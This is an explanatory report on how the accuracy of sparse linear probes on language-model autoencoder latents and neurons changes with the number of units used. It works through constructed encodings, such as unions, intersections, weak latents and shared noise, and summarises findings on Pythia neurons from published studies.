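# How the accuracy of sparse probes changes with the number of autoencoder latents

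## Sparse probes on autoencoder latents, and the curve they produce

A sparse probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept, such as "this text is in French", from a few of a neural network's internal units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's internal state in terms of a large dictionary of new units, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. To study how a language model stores a concept, researchers fit a probe on one latent, then two, then more, and plot its performance on examples not used to fit it against k, the number of latents it may use. The shape of this curve gives a partial clue to how the concept is spread over the dictionary.

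### Activations, probes and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, each token is represented by a list of numbers called the activation vector. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied the Pythia models, an open family built for research. The activation vector has 512 entries in the smallest model they studied and 4,096 in the largest.

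A linear probe multiplies each entry of an activation vector x by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Ordinary logistic regression finds the weights that best fit a set of labelled examples. If the probe then works on new examples, the activations must contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A dense probe, which uses the whole activation vector, is usually the baseline, but it gives little idea of which units matter.

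Neurons, the individual entries of a layer's output just after its non-linear step, are the obvious units to look at, but they are hard to label. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features (recognisable properties of the input) than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, one neuron that responds to several features does not prove superposition, because the same thing would happen if the directions did not overlap but also did not line up with the neurons.

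Their paper shows how overlap can work with an example of five features in two dimensions, whose directions are spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. The check for each feature projects the activation onto that feature's direction, subtracts 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees, which is what an active neighbour would contribute) and sets any negative result to zero. When one feature is active, its own check gives a positive number and the other four give zero. When two features 144 degrees apart are active, both of their checks give zero, while the check for the inactive feature between them gives a positive number. Superposition therefore causes few errors only when few features are active at once.

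### Sparse autoencoders and the hope of one latent per concept

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) relies on that sparsity to pull the overlapping directions apart. It has two halves, an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activation vector x into a longer vector z with one entry per latent. ReLU replaces negative values by zero, so each latent has an activation of zero or more. The decoder holds one direction per latent, scales each direction by the latent's activation, and adds them up to rebuild the original vector. In the basic version set out by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark suite for autoencoders, training minimises

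$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

which is the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total activation of the latents. A larger λ pushes more latents to zero. No labels enter into it, so whatever concepts the latents match, they match without anyone having asked for them.

The width of an SAE is the total number of latents in its dictionary. Its L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, includes widths from about 16,000 to about a million. An L0 between 20 and 200 is typical in the literature.

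Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained such an autoencoder on a one-layer model and extracted many interpretable features. Anthropic's announcement of the paper reports that a layer of 512 neurons was decomposed into more than 4,000 features. This raised the hope that each latent would represent one concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, explain the reasoning behind this hope: if a model represents concepts as directions, and only a few are active at a time, an SAE should be able to recover them despite superposition. They also describe two ways real dictionaries fall short: feature splitting, where several latents each cover a recognisable part of one concept, and feature absorption, where a general latent fails to fire in some cases because a more specific latent represents the concept there.

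### How to fit a k-sparse probe

Gurnee and colleagues define a k-sparse probe as a linear classifier with at most k non-zero weights. They used it on neurons. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adapted the one-unit version to latents. With latents, the procedure runs roughly like this:

1. Collect texts with and without the concept, label them, and set some aside for testing. Karvonen and colleagues draw 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples per task.
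2. Run the model on every text, take the activations at one layer and encode them with the SAE. The probe needs one vector per text, not one per token. Karvonen and colleagues average each latent over the tokens; Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, keep the last token only.
3. Score every latent by how well it separates the two classes in the training examples, and rank them.
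4. Keep the top k and discard the rest.
5. Fit a logistic regression to those k latents.
6. Measure its performance on the held-out examples, then return to step 4 with the next k.

The ranking in step 3 is a shortcut, used because there are too many sets of latents to try them all. A dictionary of 16,384 latents contains 134 million pairs and roughly 10¹⁹ sets of five. At k = 1 an exhaustive search is feasible, and Gao and colleagues run one by fitting a separate probe to each latent and recording the best.

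The commonest ranking rule is mean-difference selection. Kantamneni and colleagues choose the k latents with the highest score

$$s_i = \left|\mu_i^{+} - \mu_i^{-}\right|$$

where $\mu_i^{+}$ is the average activation of latent i over the training examples with the concept and $\mu_i^{-}$ is its average over those without it. Because of the absolute value, a latent that marks the absence of the concept counts as much as one that marks its presence. For the task of recognising male historical figures, the best single latent they found responds to references to women.

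The rule is fast, but its scores depend on how strongly a latent fires as well as how reliably. Suppose one latent fires at strength 10 on 30% of the positive examples, another fires at strength 2 on all of them, and neither ever fires on a negative. Their scores are 3 and 2, so a probe with k = 1 uses the first latent, although the second would have classified every example correctly.

Chanin and colleagues instead select latents by fitting a logistic regression to all of them at once, with an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty drives many weights to zero or close to it. They then keep the k latents with the largest weights and fit a new probe to those. Because the weights are fitted jointly, a latent that merely duplicates another tends not to be selected, whereas the mean difference would rank both highly.

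The selection rule affects the curve. Gurnee and colleagues compared rules on neurons, averaging the F1 score (a performance measure defined below) over many models and features. Mean-difference selection rose from 0.832 at k = 1 to 0.890 at k = 8. Selection by L1 weights started lower, at 0.818, but overtook mean-difference selection at k = 3 and ended at 0.906. Its total rise was about 50% larger on the same models and features. The L1 rule also took about 27 times as long to run, which helps explain why the cruder mean-difference rule remains popular.

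*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead ranks latents by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a latent fires reduces uncertainty about the label, and fits probes with 1, 20 and 100 latents. It also repeats the selection inside every training fold when tuning the probe. This precaution matters under any ranking rule, because ranking latents on the examples later used for scoring leaks information about their labels into the probe.

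### Measuring performance

Suppose a probe is tested on ten held-out texts, four with the concept and six without. It gives the four positives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the six negatives 0.7, 0.55, 0.25, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. If anything above 0.5 counts as a "yes", the probe has three true positives, one false negative, two false positives and four true negatives.

| Measure | Meaning | Value here |
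|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all answers that are right | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| Precision | share of "yes" answers that are right | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Recall | share of positives that get a "yes" | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.67 |
| AUC | share of positive–negative pairs in which the positive has the higher probability | 21/24 = 0.875 |

AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. AUC does not depend on the choice of any one threshold. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

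The same improvement can look much larger on one of these measures than on another. Suppose that one test example in ten is positive, and a latent fires on half of the positives and on nothing else. Accuracy is 0.95, while F1 is 0.67. Adding a second latent that fires only on the other half raises both to 1, a gain of 0.05 in accuracy and 0.33 in F1.

### What the curve plots

The accuracy curve plots test performance (accuracy, AUC or F1) against k. With a single ranking, the sets of latents are nested, so the top three include the top two. A probe with k + 1 latents can reproduce the probe with k by giving the added latent a weight of zero. The lowest achievable training loss therefore never rises as k grows.

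This guarantee does not extend to the test examples. A probe overfits when it relies on a latent that separates the classes in the training set only by luck, or because it tracks something that happens to accompany the concept there. Such a probe will do worse on other data. Kantamneni and colleagues used k = 16 partly because such probes may overfit less than their larger ones with k = 128. They also took probes with eight latents, asked a language model to rank those latents by relevance, and cut the probes down according to that ranking. On deliberately altered test data (English phrases translated into French, for instance), going from eight latents to one raised AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another. They concluded that a third task needed all eight. These modest gains show that extra latents can make a probe worse.

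The papers also differ in which values of k they test. Chanin and colleagues fit a probe at every k from 1 to 15, Karvonen and colleagues fit probes only at 1, 2 and 5, and Kantamneni and colleagues double k from 1 up to 512. Doubling from 64 to 128 adds 64 latents at once, so a jump in accuracy at that step cannot be attributed to any one of them.

### Two meanings of "number of latents"

The "number of latents" can mean k, the number a probe uses, or width, the number in the autoencoder. For example, one of the Gemma Scope SAEs that Chanin and colleagues examined has a width of about 16,000 and an L0 of 105, meaning that about 105 latents are active on a typical token. A probe with k = 2 uses two of the 16,000. Raising k to 3 adds a latent to the probe without changing the autoencoder, whereas raising the width requires training a new autoencoder, which may divide the same concept among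 its latents differently.

The letter k adds to the confusion. Gao and colleagues train autoencoders that keep only the k largest latents on each token and set the others to zero. This k fixes L0, not the number of latents a probe may use.

Width also affects the accuracy of a probe with fixed k, because the ranking step picks from the entire dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that single-latent probes were about as accurate on SAEs with core parts frozen at random starting values as on fully trained ones. Its explanation is that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

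### Gradual and sudden gains

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives the usual interpretation of high accuracy at small k, which is that a concept lines up with a small number of latents. The shape of the curve is harder to interpret. Accuracy may climb a little with each latent, or it may show a sudden gain, a rise between two neighbouring values of k that is much larger than the rises around it. Chanin notes that a human concept can be a composition of simpler features, so that "is the letter L" might be, inside the model, "is capital L or lowercase l". A sudden gain could then occur when the probe adds a latent for the missing feature. It could also occur because the autoencoder has split a concept that the model represents as a single feature, or because the ranking placed a good latent too low.

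## A constructed example: the curve that each kind of encoding produces

In a real model, we don't know how a concept is spread over the latents, so a sudden gain in probe accuracy is hard to explain. It is easier to assume an encoding and work out the curve it would produce. Except where a paper is named, the figures below were calculated for this report from simple assumptions, not measured on any model.

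Half of the texts have the concept and half do not. The test set is so large that luck plays no part, and the probe has the best weights that a linear classifier could have. Unless stated otherwise, a latent either fires at one fixed strength or stays at zero. Let t be the share of positive texts on which a latent fires, and f the share of negative texts. A positive outranks a negative if the latent fires on the positive alone, and the two tie if it fires on both or on neither. Counting a tie as half gives

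$$\text{AUC} = t(1-f) + \tfrac12\big[tf + (1-t)(1-f)\big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{t-f}{2}$$

### One dedicated latent

Suppose a latent fires on 95% of positives and 2% of negatives. At k = 1 the AUC is 0.5 + 0.93/2 = 0.965, so all the other latents together can add at most 0.035. If the second latent fires on half of the positives that the first one misses, and on no negatives, the AUC rises to 0.978. The curve starts high and stays nearly flat, as one would expect if the dictionary had one latent for the concept.

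### A union of separate parts

Now let the concept be "this text is in a Scandinavian language", in a dictionary with one latent each for Danish, Norwegian and Swedish and none for the whole group. More generally, let a concept consist of m equal parts that do not overlap, each with a latent that never fires on a negative. A probe with k of these latents catches a share k/m of the positives and raises no false alarms. Its precision is 1 and its recall is k/m, so

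$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac12 + \frac{k}{2m}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2k}{m+k}$$

With two parts, F1 rises from 0.67 at k = 1 to 1 at k = 2, and AUC rises from 0.75 to 1. With 64 parts, the first latent brings AUC to only 0.508, and each further latent adds 0.0078. The probe needs 32 latents to reach an AUC of 0.75 and all 64 to reach 1.

AUC rises in a straight line here, while F1 rises by less with each added latent. For a concept in four parts, AUC is 0.63, 0.75, 0.88 and 1 as the probe goes from one latent to four, and F1 is 0.40, 0.67, 0.86 and 1. A reader who saw only the F1 curve might conclude that the first two latents matter more than the last two, although all four cover the same number of texts.

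Real parts are seldom equal. If four latents cover 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% of the positives, AUC is 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 1 for k = 1 to 4. Mean-difference selection takes these latents in order of the share they cover, provided they all fire at the same strength, so no rise in AUC can be larger than the one before it. The curve for a correctly ranked union can therefore flatten abruptly, but it cannot start to rise abruptly after a flat stretch. The jump with two equal parts also fits this rule, because the first latent raises AUC from 0.5 (guessing) to 0.75 and the second adds the same 0.25. The second step looks sudden because the plot begins at k = 1 and the curve is flat after k = 2.

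You can't tell from a union curve whether the model has a feature for the whole concept. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, discusses codes for coloured shapes, borrowed from an older neuroscience paper. In a "local" code, every combination of colour and shape has its own neuron. Olah points out that a linear probe for "red" would succeed on this code, yet it would be odd to say that the code has a "red" feature. With four colours and four shapes, all equally common, such a probe needs four units to reach an AUC of 1 and follows the four-part curve above. In a "compositional" code, which has one neuron per colour and one per shape, the probe needs only one unit.

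The advantage reverses for "red circle". The local code needs one unit, while the compositional code needs two, because "red" alone also fires on three of the other fifteen combinations and so has an AUC of 0.90. The curve therefore depends as much on which concept the researcher labels as on the dictionary.

### An intersection of features

"Red circle" is an intersection because both features must be present. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player, which a model may well represent with separate features for "living", "female" and "plays soccer". Suppose each of three features has its own perfect latent, and the negatives divide evenly among the other seven combinations.

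Every positive activates all three latents. One latent also fires on three of the seven kinds of negative, so the AUC at k = 1 is 0.79. Only one kind of negative activates both of the first two latents, so the AUC at k = 2 is 0.93. The third latent separates that kind from the positives, which brings the AUC to 1. Starting from 0.5, the AUC rises by 0.29, 0.14 and 0.07, with each rise half the size of the last. An intersection like this produces a curve that climbs fast and then levels off.

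This result depends heavily on the negatives. Suppose every negative is a near miss that lacks exactly one of the three features, with each feature missing equally often. Each latent then fires on two thirds of the negatives, any two fire together on one third, and the AUC for one, two and three latents is 0.67, 0.83 and 1. A union of three parts gives the same values, because the negatives now form such a union (not living, not female, not a soccer player) and AUC treats the two classes symmetrically.

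Easy negatives have the opposite effect. If the negatives are ordinary texts, and each feature appears independently in a tenth of all texts, the first latent alone gives an AUC of 0.95 and adding the second raises it to 0.995. The intersection then looks like a concept with a dedicated latent. Gurnee and colleagues warn of the same problem in building datasets, because a probe trained to tell politicians' names from random tokens may have found only a feature for people.

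Precision and recall distinguish a union from an intersection where AUC cannot. In the two matching curves, the union probe with one latent has precision 1 and recall 0.33, because it misses the parts of the union it has no latent for. The intersection probe has recall 1 and precision 0.60, because it accepts near misses.

High recall with low precision has another possible cause, however. Suppose several latents fire on every positive but also on unrelated negatives, a different random set for each latent. This is how superposition looks when it survives in the units that a probe reads. If each latent fires on a share q of the negatives, then all k fire together on a share q^k, and

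$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \tfrac12 q^{k}$$

Setting q = 3/7 makes the AUC with one latent the same as for the intersection. The AUC is then 0.79, 0.91, 0.96 and 0.98 with one to four latents, while the intersection gave 0.79, 0.93 and 1 with one to three. With a few hundred test examples, it would be hard to tell the two apart until the third latent. Gurnee and colleagues had already encountered this ambiguity between superposition and composition in neurons.

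### Many weak latents

So far, each latent has detected something precisely. A concept can also be encoded weakly across many latents, none of which predicts it well alone. In the model of this case, activations are no longer simply on or off. Each latent's activation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred a distance d higher for positives than for negatives. Adding a constant to both classes keeps the activations above zero without affecting the probe. The latents vary independently within each class.

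The best probe weights them equally. Adding up k latents moves the two class averages kd apart, but the random variation partly cancels, so the standard deviation of the sum grows only to √k. AUC, the chance that a positive has a higher sum than a negative, is therefore

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{kd}{\sqrt{2k}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With d = 0.5, AUC is 0.64 at k = 1, 0.76 at k = 4, 0.92 at k = 16 and 0.998 at k = 64. The curve is gradual throughout, and each latent adds less than the one before.

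The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection* (Guyon and Elisseeff, 2003) illustrates this with two variables, each of which separates the classes by two standard deviations. Either variable alone gives an AUC of 0.92. If the two vary independently within each class, their sum has an AUC of 0.98. If they rise and fall together almost perfectly within each class, the second adds nothing. If they vary in opposite directions within each class, adding them cancels nearly all of the noise and AUC reaches 1. A rule that scores each variable separately gives the same scores in all three cases.

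Latents in one layer of a language model are unlikely to be fully independent. Suppose every pair of the weak latents has a correlation of 0.1 within each class. AUC then falls from 0.92 to 0.81 at k = 16 and from 0.998 to 0.85 at k = 64, and it cannot exceed 0.87 however many latents are added. Lebedev (2014), in *How to read neuron-dropping curves?*, makes the same distinction for brain recordings, where researchers plot how well they can decode a movement against the number of neurons they use. Adding neurons averages out the noise peculiar to each one but not the noise they all share. A plateau below 1 is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information, since shared noise can also produce one.

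### Codes that a linear probe cannot read

Some encodings contain the concept in full but still produce a flat curve at 0.5. Olah's "dense" code represents sixteen coloured shapes with four on-off neurons by giving each shape its own pattern. Suppose the four red shapes have the patterns 0000, 0011, 1100 and 1111. Each neuron is on for half of the red shapes and half of the others. Swapping every 0 and 1 turns each red pattern into another red pattern, and each non-red pattern into another non-red pattern. The probe's scores for both classes are therefore symmetric around the same value, whatever weights it uses. The AUC is 0.5 at every k, although someone with the list of patterns could identify the colour without error.

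Guyon and Elisseeff give a smaller case, in which an example is positive if exactly one of two features is present. Neither feature separates the classes alone, and the two together separate them only with a nonlinear boundary. An SAE can make the classes linearly separable if, besides a latent for each feature, it has a third latent that fires only when both are present. The third latent alone gives an AUC of 0.75, since it rules out half of the negatives. With all three, the probe can add the first two activations and subtract twice the third, which gives 1 for every positive and 0 for every negative. However, the first two latents each have the same mean in both classes, so mean-difference selection gives them no priority, and the curve would stay at 0.75 for a long stretch before rising again.

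### How the choice of k makes a steady climb look sudden

In these examples k has so far gone up one latent at a time. When k doubles at each step, the number of latents added doubles too, and the 64-part union looks entirely different:

| k | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-part union: AUC | 0.508 | 0.516 | 0.531 | 0.563 | 0.625 | 0.750 | 1.000 |
| Rise per latent added | – | 0.0078 | 0.0078 | 0.0078 | 0.0078 | 0.0078 | 0.0078 |
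| Weak latents, d = 0.5: AUC | 0.638 | 0.691 | 0.760 | 0.841 | 0.921 | 0.977 | 0.998 |
| Rise per latent added | – | 0.053 | 0.034 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0035 | 0.0006 |

When the values of k are equally spaced on the plot, the curve for the union rises only slightly over the first four steps and then by 0.25 at the last one. The last step is large because it adds 32 latents; the 33rd latent contributes exactly as much as the 2nd. The jump could be mistaken for a sign that the concept suddenly emerges at 64 latents. The curve for the weak latents becomes a gentle S, steepest between k = 4 and k = 16, although each latent adds less than the one before it.

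Small grids have the same problem. With k = 1, 2 and 5, a union of five equal parts gives 0.6, 0.7 and 1, so the last rise is three times the first. With the values 1, 20 and 100 used in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, a union of a hundred parts gives 0.505, 0.60 and 1. Dividing each rise by the number of latents added corrects for this in both cases, because a union's latents contribute equally. It does not help when one of the 32 latents added between k = 32 and k = 64 produced the whole rise, which only a probe at every k in that range can show.

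Averaging over random subsets hides sudden gains and does not create them. Lebedev simulated 50 neurons, one carrying the signal and 49 producing noise, and decoded from random subsets of every size. The average curve rose gradually because a larger subset is more likely to contain the one good neuron. With the dedicated latent from the beginning of this section among 49 useless ones, the average AUC for k latents is 0.5 + 0.465k/50, a straight line from 0.51 to 0.965. In any single random order, the curve jumps once, when the good latent is added, and is otherwise flat. A ranked order would put the good latent first. Lebedev advises showing a ranked curve and each neuron's contribution alongside the average curve.

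Averaging over concepts has the same effect. If fifty concepts each have a single jump, at fifty different values of k, their mean curve is a smooth slope unlike any of the individual curves.

### How the order of selection creates a sudden gain

Ranking latents one by one can be optimal. Guyon and Elisseeff cite a case with a standard linear classifier, variables that are uncorrelated within each class, and a score that divides the difference between the classes by the spread within them. The ranking may not be optimal when latents depend on one another.

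Suppose latent A has an activation of 10, plus 1 if the text is positive, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2. Latent B has an activation of 10 plus the same noise, so only the noise makes it vary. The constant 10 almost always keeps both activations above zero. On a positive text where the noise is 3, A is 14 and B is 13. On a negative text with the same noise, both are 13. Subtracting B from A leaves 1 for every positive text and 0 for every negative text.

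A alone gives an AUC of 0.64, because its signal is half the size of its noise. B alone gives 0.5, and the two together give 1. But B has the same average in both classes, so its expected mean-difference score is zero, and mean-difference selection picks it last or at a position determined by chance. If every other latent is useless, the curve stays at 0.64 until B is added, perhaps thousands of latents later, and then jumps to 1. A reader might well conclude that B encodes the missing part of the concept, although B contains no information about the concept.

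The effect does not require perfect cancellation, which is artificial. If B also has its own noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the pair reaches 0.93, and with a standard deviation of 1 it reaches 0.79. Lebedev describes the same effect among neurons, where those poorly tuned to a movement can improve decoding if they share noise with well-tuned ones, because the decoder uses them to subtract that noise.

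A selection rule that considers latents jointly has a better chance of finding B. Forward selection, one of the methods that Guyon and Elisseeff review, adds at each step the variable that most improves the fit given those already chosen. It would pick B right after A, but it would have to try every remaining latent alongside A to do so. The L1 rule can also give B a large negative weight. Prefiltering can undo this advantage. Gurnee and colleagues have a search method that provably finds the best small set of neurons, but to save time they run it only on the neurons with the largest mean differences, so a neuron like B could be excluded before the search begins.

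**Duplicates.** Suppose a concept has two parts, covering 60% and 40% of the positives, and the dictionary has three near-identical latents for the larger part and one for the smaller. The mean differences are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The probe takes the three copies first, so AUC stays at 0.80 from k = 1 to k = 3 and rises to 1 at k = 4. With only one latent for the larger part, AUC would reach 1 at k = 2. The fourth latent raises AUC because it covers the missing part of the concept, but the rise is delayed until k = 4 because of the duplicates.

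Ranking latents by mean difference favors those that fire strongly, so it can also place a precise latent late in the order. Suppose the dedicated latent fires on 95% of positives and 2% of negatives, but at a strength of only 1. Its score is 0.93. Suppose 20 other latents fire independently at a strength of 20, on 30% of positives and 25% of negatives. Each has an AUC of only 0.525, but its score is 20 × 0.05 = 1, so all 20 come before the dedicated latent. The curve rises slowly from 0.525 at k = 1 to about 0.64 at k = 20, then jumps to 0.97 at k = 21. If the latents were ordered by how well each separates the classes, the curve would start at 0.965.

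Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, acknowledge this weakness in their own probes for spam and dishonesty. They keep the unadjusted rule because they use 1,024 latents and, by their account, Kantamneni and colleagues found that normalising helped only below k = 32. The rule is reasonable for a probe meant to perform well, since a latent ranked 20 places too low is still selected, but it is a poor choice for measuring accuracy at small k.

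This problem is easy to fix. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) converts each latent's activations to z-scores (distances from the latent's average, in units of its standard deviation) before it takes the mean difference. In the example, this gives the dedicated latent a score of 1.86 and the loud ones 0.11. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses the mutual information between firing and label, which ignores activation size and gives the dedicated latent 0.79 bits and the loud ones 0.002. Neither rule would pick out the noise-carrying latent B, because it has no mean difference on any scale and fires on practically every text whatever its label.

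When the training set is limited, chance also affects the order in which the probe adds latents. With 2,000 training texts in each class, a latent for one part of the 64-part union fires on about 31 positives and no negatives, so at a strength of 1 it scores 0.016. A useless latent that fires at the same strength on half of all texts, regardless of label, will have slightly different averages in the two classes by chance, and the difference will exceed 0.016 about one time in three. In a dictionary with a hundred such useless latents, about thirty would rank ahead of the precise ones. The measured curve would then climb more slowly than the formula predicts, and it could be flat where the probe added several useless latents in a row.

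### Encodings and their curves

All values in the table are AUCs. Several rows have the same or nearly the same values even though their encodings differ. In the rows with the largest jumps, the ranking or the choice of k determines where the jump occurs.

| Encoding | AUC as k grows | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| One dedicated latent | 0.965, then at most 0.035 more | high and flat |
| Intersection of three features, ordinary texts as negatives | 0.95, 0.995, 1 | high and flat |
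| Union of two equal parts | 0.75, 1 | one leap, then flat |
| Union of three equal parts | 0.67, 0.83, 1 | straight climb |
| Intersection of three features, near misses as negatives | 0.67, 0.83, 1 | straight climb |
| Intersection of three features, evenly mixed negatives | 0.79, 0.93, 1 | fast, then levelling off |
| Latents with unrelated false alarms (superposition) | 0.79, 0.91, 0.96, 0.98 | fast, then levelling off |
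| Many weak, independent latents | 0.64, 0.69, 0.73, 0.76, … 0.998 at k = 64 | long gradual climb |
| Union of 64 equal parts, every k | 0.508, 0.516, 0.523, … 1 at k = 64 | long straight climb |
| Union of 64 equal parts, k doubled | … 0.63, 0.75, 1 | late leap |
| Signal and its shared noise in separate latents | 0.64 until the second latent comes in, then 1 | late leap |
| Two parts, the larger one in triplicate | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 1 | late leap |
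| One dedicated latent behind 20 loud ones | 0.53 rising to 0.64, then 0.97 at k = 21 | late leap |
| Dense code | 0.5 at every k | flat at chance |

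## Sparse probes on the neurons of Pythia models

Gurnee and colleagues probed neurons because SAEs for language models were not yet widely available when they published their study in May 2023. Earlier researchers had already ranked neurons and probed the best few. Gurnee and colleagues did this for more than 100 features and many values of k, and suggested using sparse probing to check methods for taking features out of superposition. Most later work in this line probes latents, but neurons can still be useful. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons account for nearly all of how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to their subjects, and that neurons do this about as compactly as SAE latents.

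### Seven models and ten groups of features

The seven Pythia models range from 70 million parameters, with 12,288 neurons in six layers, to 6.9 billion parameters, with 524,288 neurons in 32 layers. The features come in ten groups: natural language, programming language, source of the document, part of speech, grammatical dependency, word form (such as verb tense), plain-text properties (such as capital letters), compound words, parts of LaTeX documents, and facts about people. Each feature is a yes-or-no question about a text or a token. For natural languages, the probe uses each neuron's average activation over the text. For facts about people, it uses only the activations on the surname, because a first name would often reveal gender.

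For each model, Gurnee and colleagues report the F1 score of the best layer on held-out examples, averaged over the features in a group. This slightly favours the largest model, which has 32 layers that could score well by luck, while the smallest has six. F1 also depends on the share of positives. A probe that labelled every example positive would have an F1 of 0.67 on gender, where half of the examples are positive, and 0.20 on natural languages, where one in nine is. One group's curve can therefore lie above another's even if its neurons are no better.

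### Two ways to choose the neurons

To produce a whole curve, Gurnee and colleagues used adaptive thresholding, which works from large k to small:

1. Keep the 1,024 neurons in a layer with the largest mean differences. This is half of a layer in the smallest model and a sixteenth in the largest.
2. Fit a logistic regression to them, with a penalty on large weights.
3. Keep the neurons whose weights have the largest absolute values, and fit a new probe to those alone.
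4. Repeat step 3 with fewer and fewer neurons, from k = 256 down to k = 1.

Refitting helps when neurons duplicate one another. Two near-copies may share the weight that either would have alone, so both look less important than they are. Once one drops out, the next fit can give its weight to the other. However, a neuron dropped at k = 64 cannot return at k = 8, even if it would have been useful there.

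Optimal sparse probing avoids this by choosing all k neurons together. It fits a support vector machine, another kind of linear classifier, with at most k non-zero weights. The search keeps a lower bound on the training loss that any set of k neurons could reach, and raises the bound as it tries more sets. When the loss of the best set so far equals the bound, no other set can have a lower loss. The search is slow because even 50 neurons contain 537 million sets of eight. Gurnee and colleagues therefore searched only 50 neurons per layer and stopped the search after 60 seconds, a limit it often reached at larger k.

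They compared the selection methods on F1, averaged over models and features:

| k | Random neurons | Mean difference | Optimal sparse probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.573 | 0.832 | 0.831 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.857 | 0.861 |
| 3 | 0.663 | 0.867 | 0.876 |
| 4 | 0.690 | 0.874 | 0.884 |
| 5 | 0.712 | 0.880 | 0.891 |
| 6 | 0.729 | 0.884 | 0.896 |
| 7 | 0.743 | 0.887 | 0.899 |
| 8 | 0.755 | 0.890 | 0.902 |

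The optimal search never beats mean-difference selection by more than 0.012. Both curves flatten quickly, though the averaging may hide sudden gains in individual features.

With randomly chosen neurons, F1 rises by 0.182 between k = 1 and k = 8, about three times the rise under mean-difference selection. Information about these features is so widespread that eight random neurons do fairly well. A steady rise in F1 therefore need not mean that the added neurons have any special connection to the concept. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in probes for whether a sentence is grammatical. About ten neurons chosen with an L1 penalty work well, random sets of the same size also do reasonably well, and the gap between them is wider for smaller sets.

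For some features, no small set of neurons worked well. Sparse probes did poorly on a dataset of true and false factual statements, and performance kept improving until about k = 1,024, where accuracy reached 90% in the best layer. Gurnee and colleagues had hoped to find a "falsehood" neuron, but concluded that the probe was probably detecting a pattern that accompanies unexpected completions.

### French text and "social security"

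A probe on a single neuron (k = 1) can identify French text almost perfectly. Averaging activations over a whole text doesn't show whether a neuron responds to French in general or only to French nouns, so Gurnee and colleagues also recorded activations token by token. They found neurons that fire almost only on French text. They then set one such neuron to zero throughout and measured the increase in next-token prediction loss. In the 70-million-parameter model, the loss on French text rose by 8%, while the loss on other languages barely changed. In the largest model, the loss on French text rose by only 0.2%, so a near-perfect probe on one neuron does not show that the model relies heavily on that neuron.

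Even here, they do not claim that the neuron represents only French. It also fires on French names in other languages, and a second use would be hard to detect if it were rare enough.

A model receives a compound word such as "social security" as two tokens and has to recognise that the pair has its own meaning. For each of 21 such phrases, Gurnee and colleagues collected 2,000 snippets ending in the phrase, 4,000 ending in its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending in its second word preceded by a different word. Many single neurons separated the phrase from the other snippets almost perfectly. On a wider sample of text, however, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

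The original dataset contains too few of the texts that cause false positives, so an accuracy curve drawn from it would start high and stay nearly flat, as if the phrase had a dedicated neuron.

Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same layer that all respond to the phrase "social security". Each also responds to other phrases, sometimes more strongly, but those phrases differ from neuron to neuron. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. They describe this as the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model.

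Compound words suit this arrangement because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token, so two other phrases can't occur at once and together activate all three neurons for "social security". A text's language, by contrast, is present alongside many other features, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that avoiding interference with it may justify dedicating a whole neuron to it.

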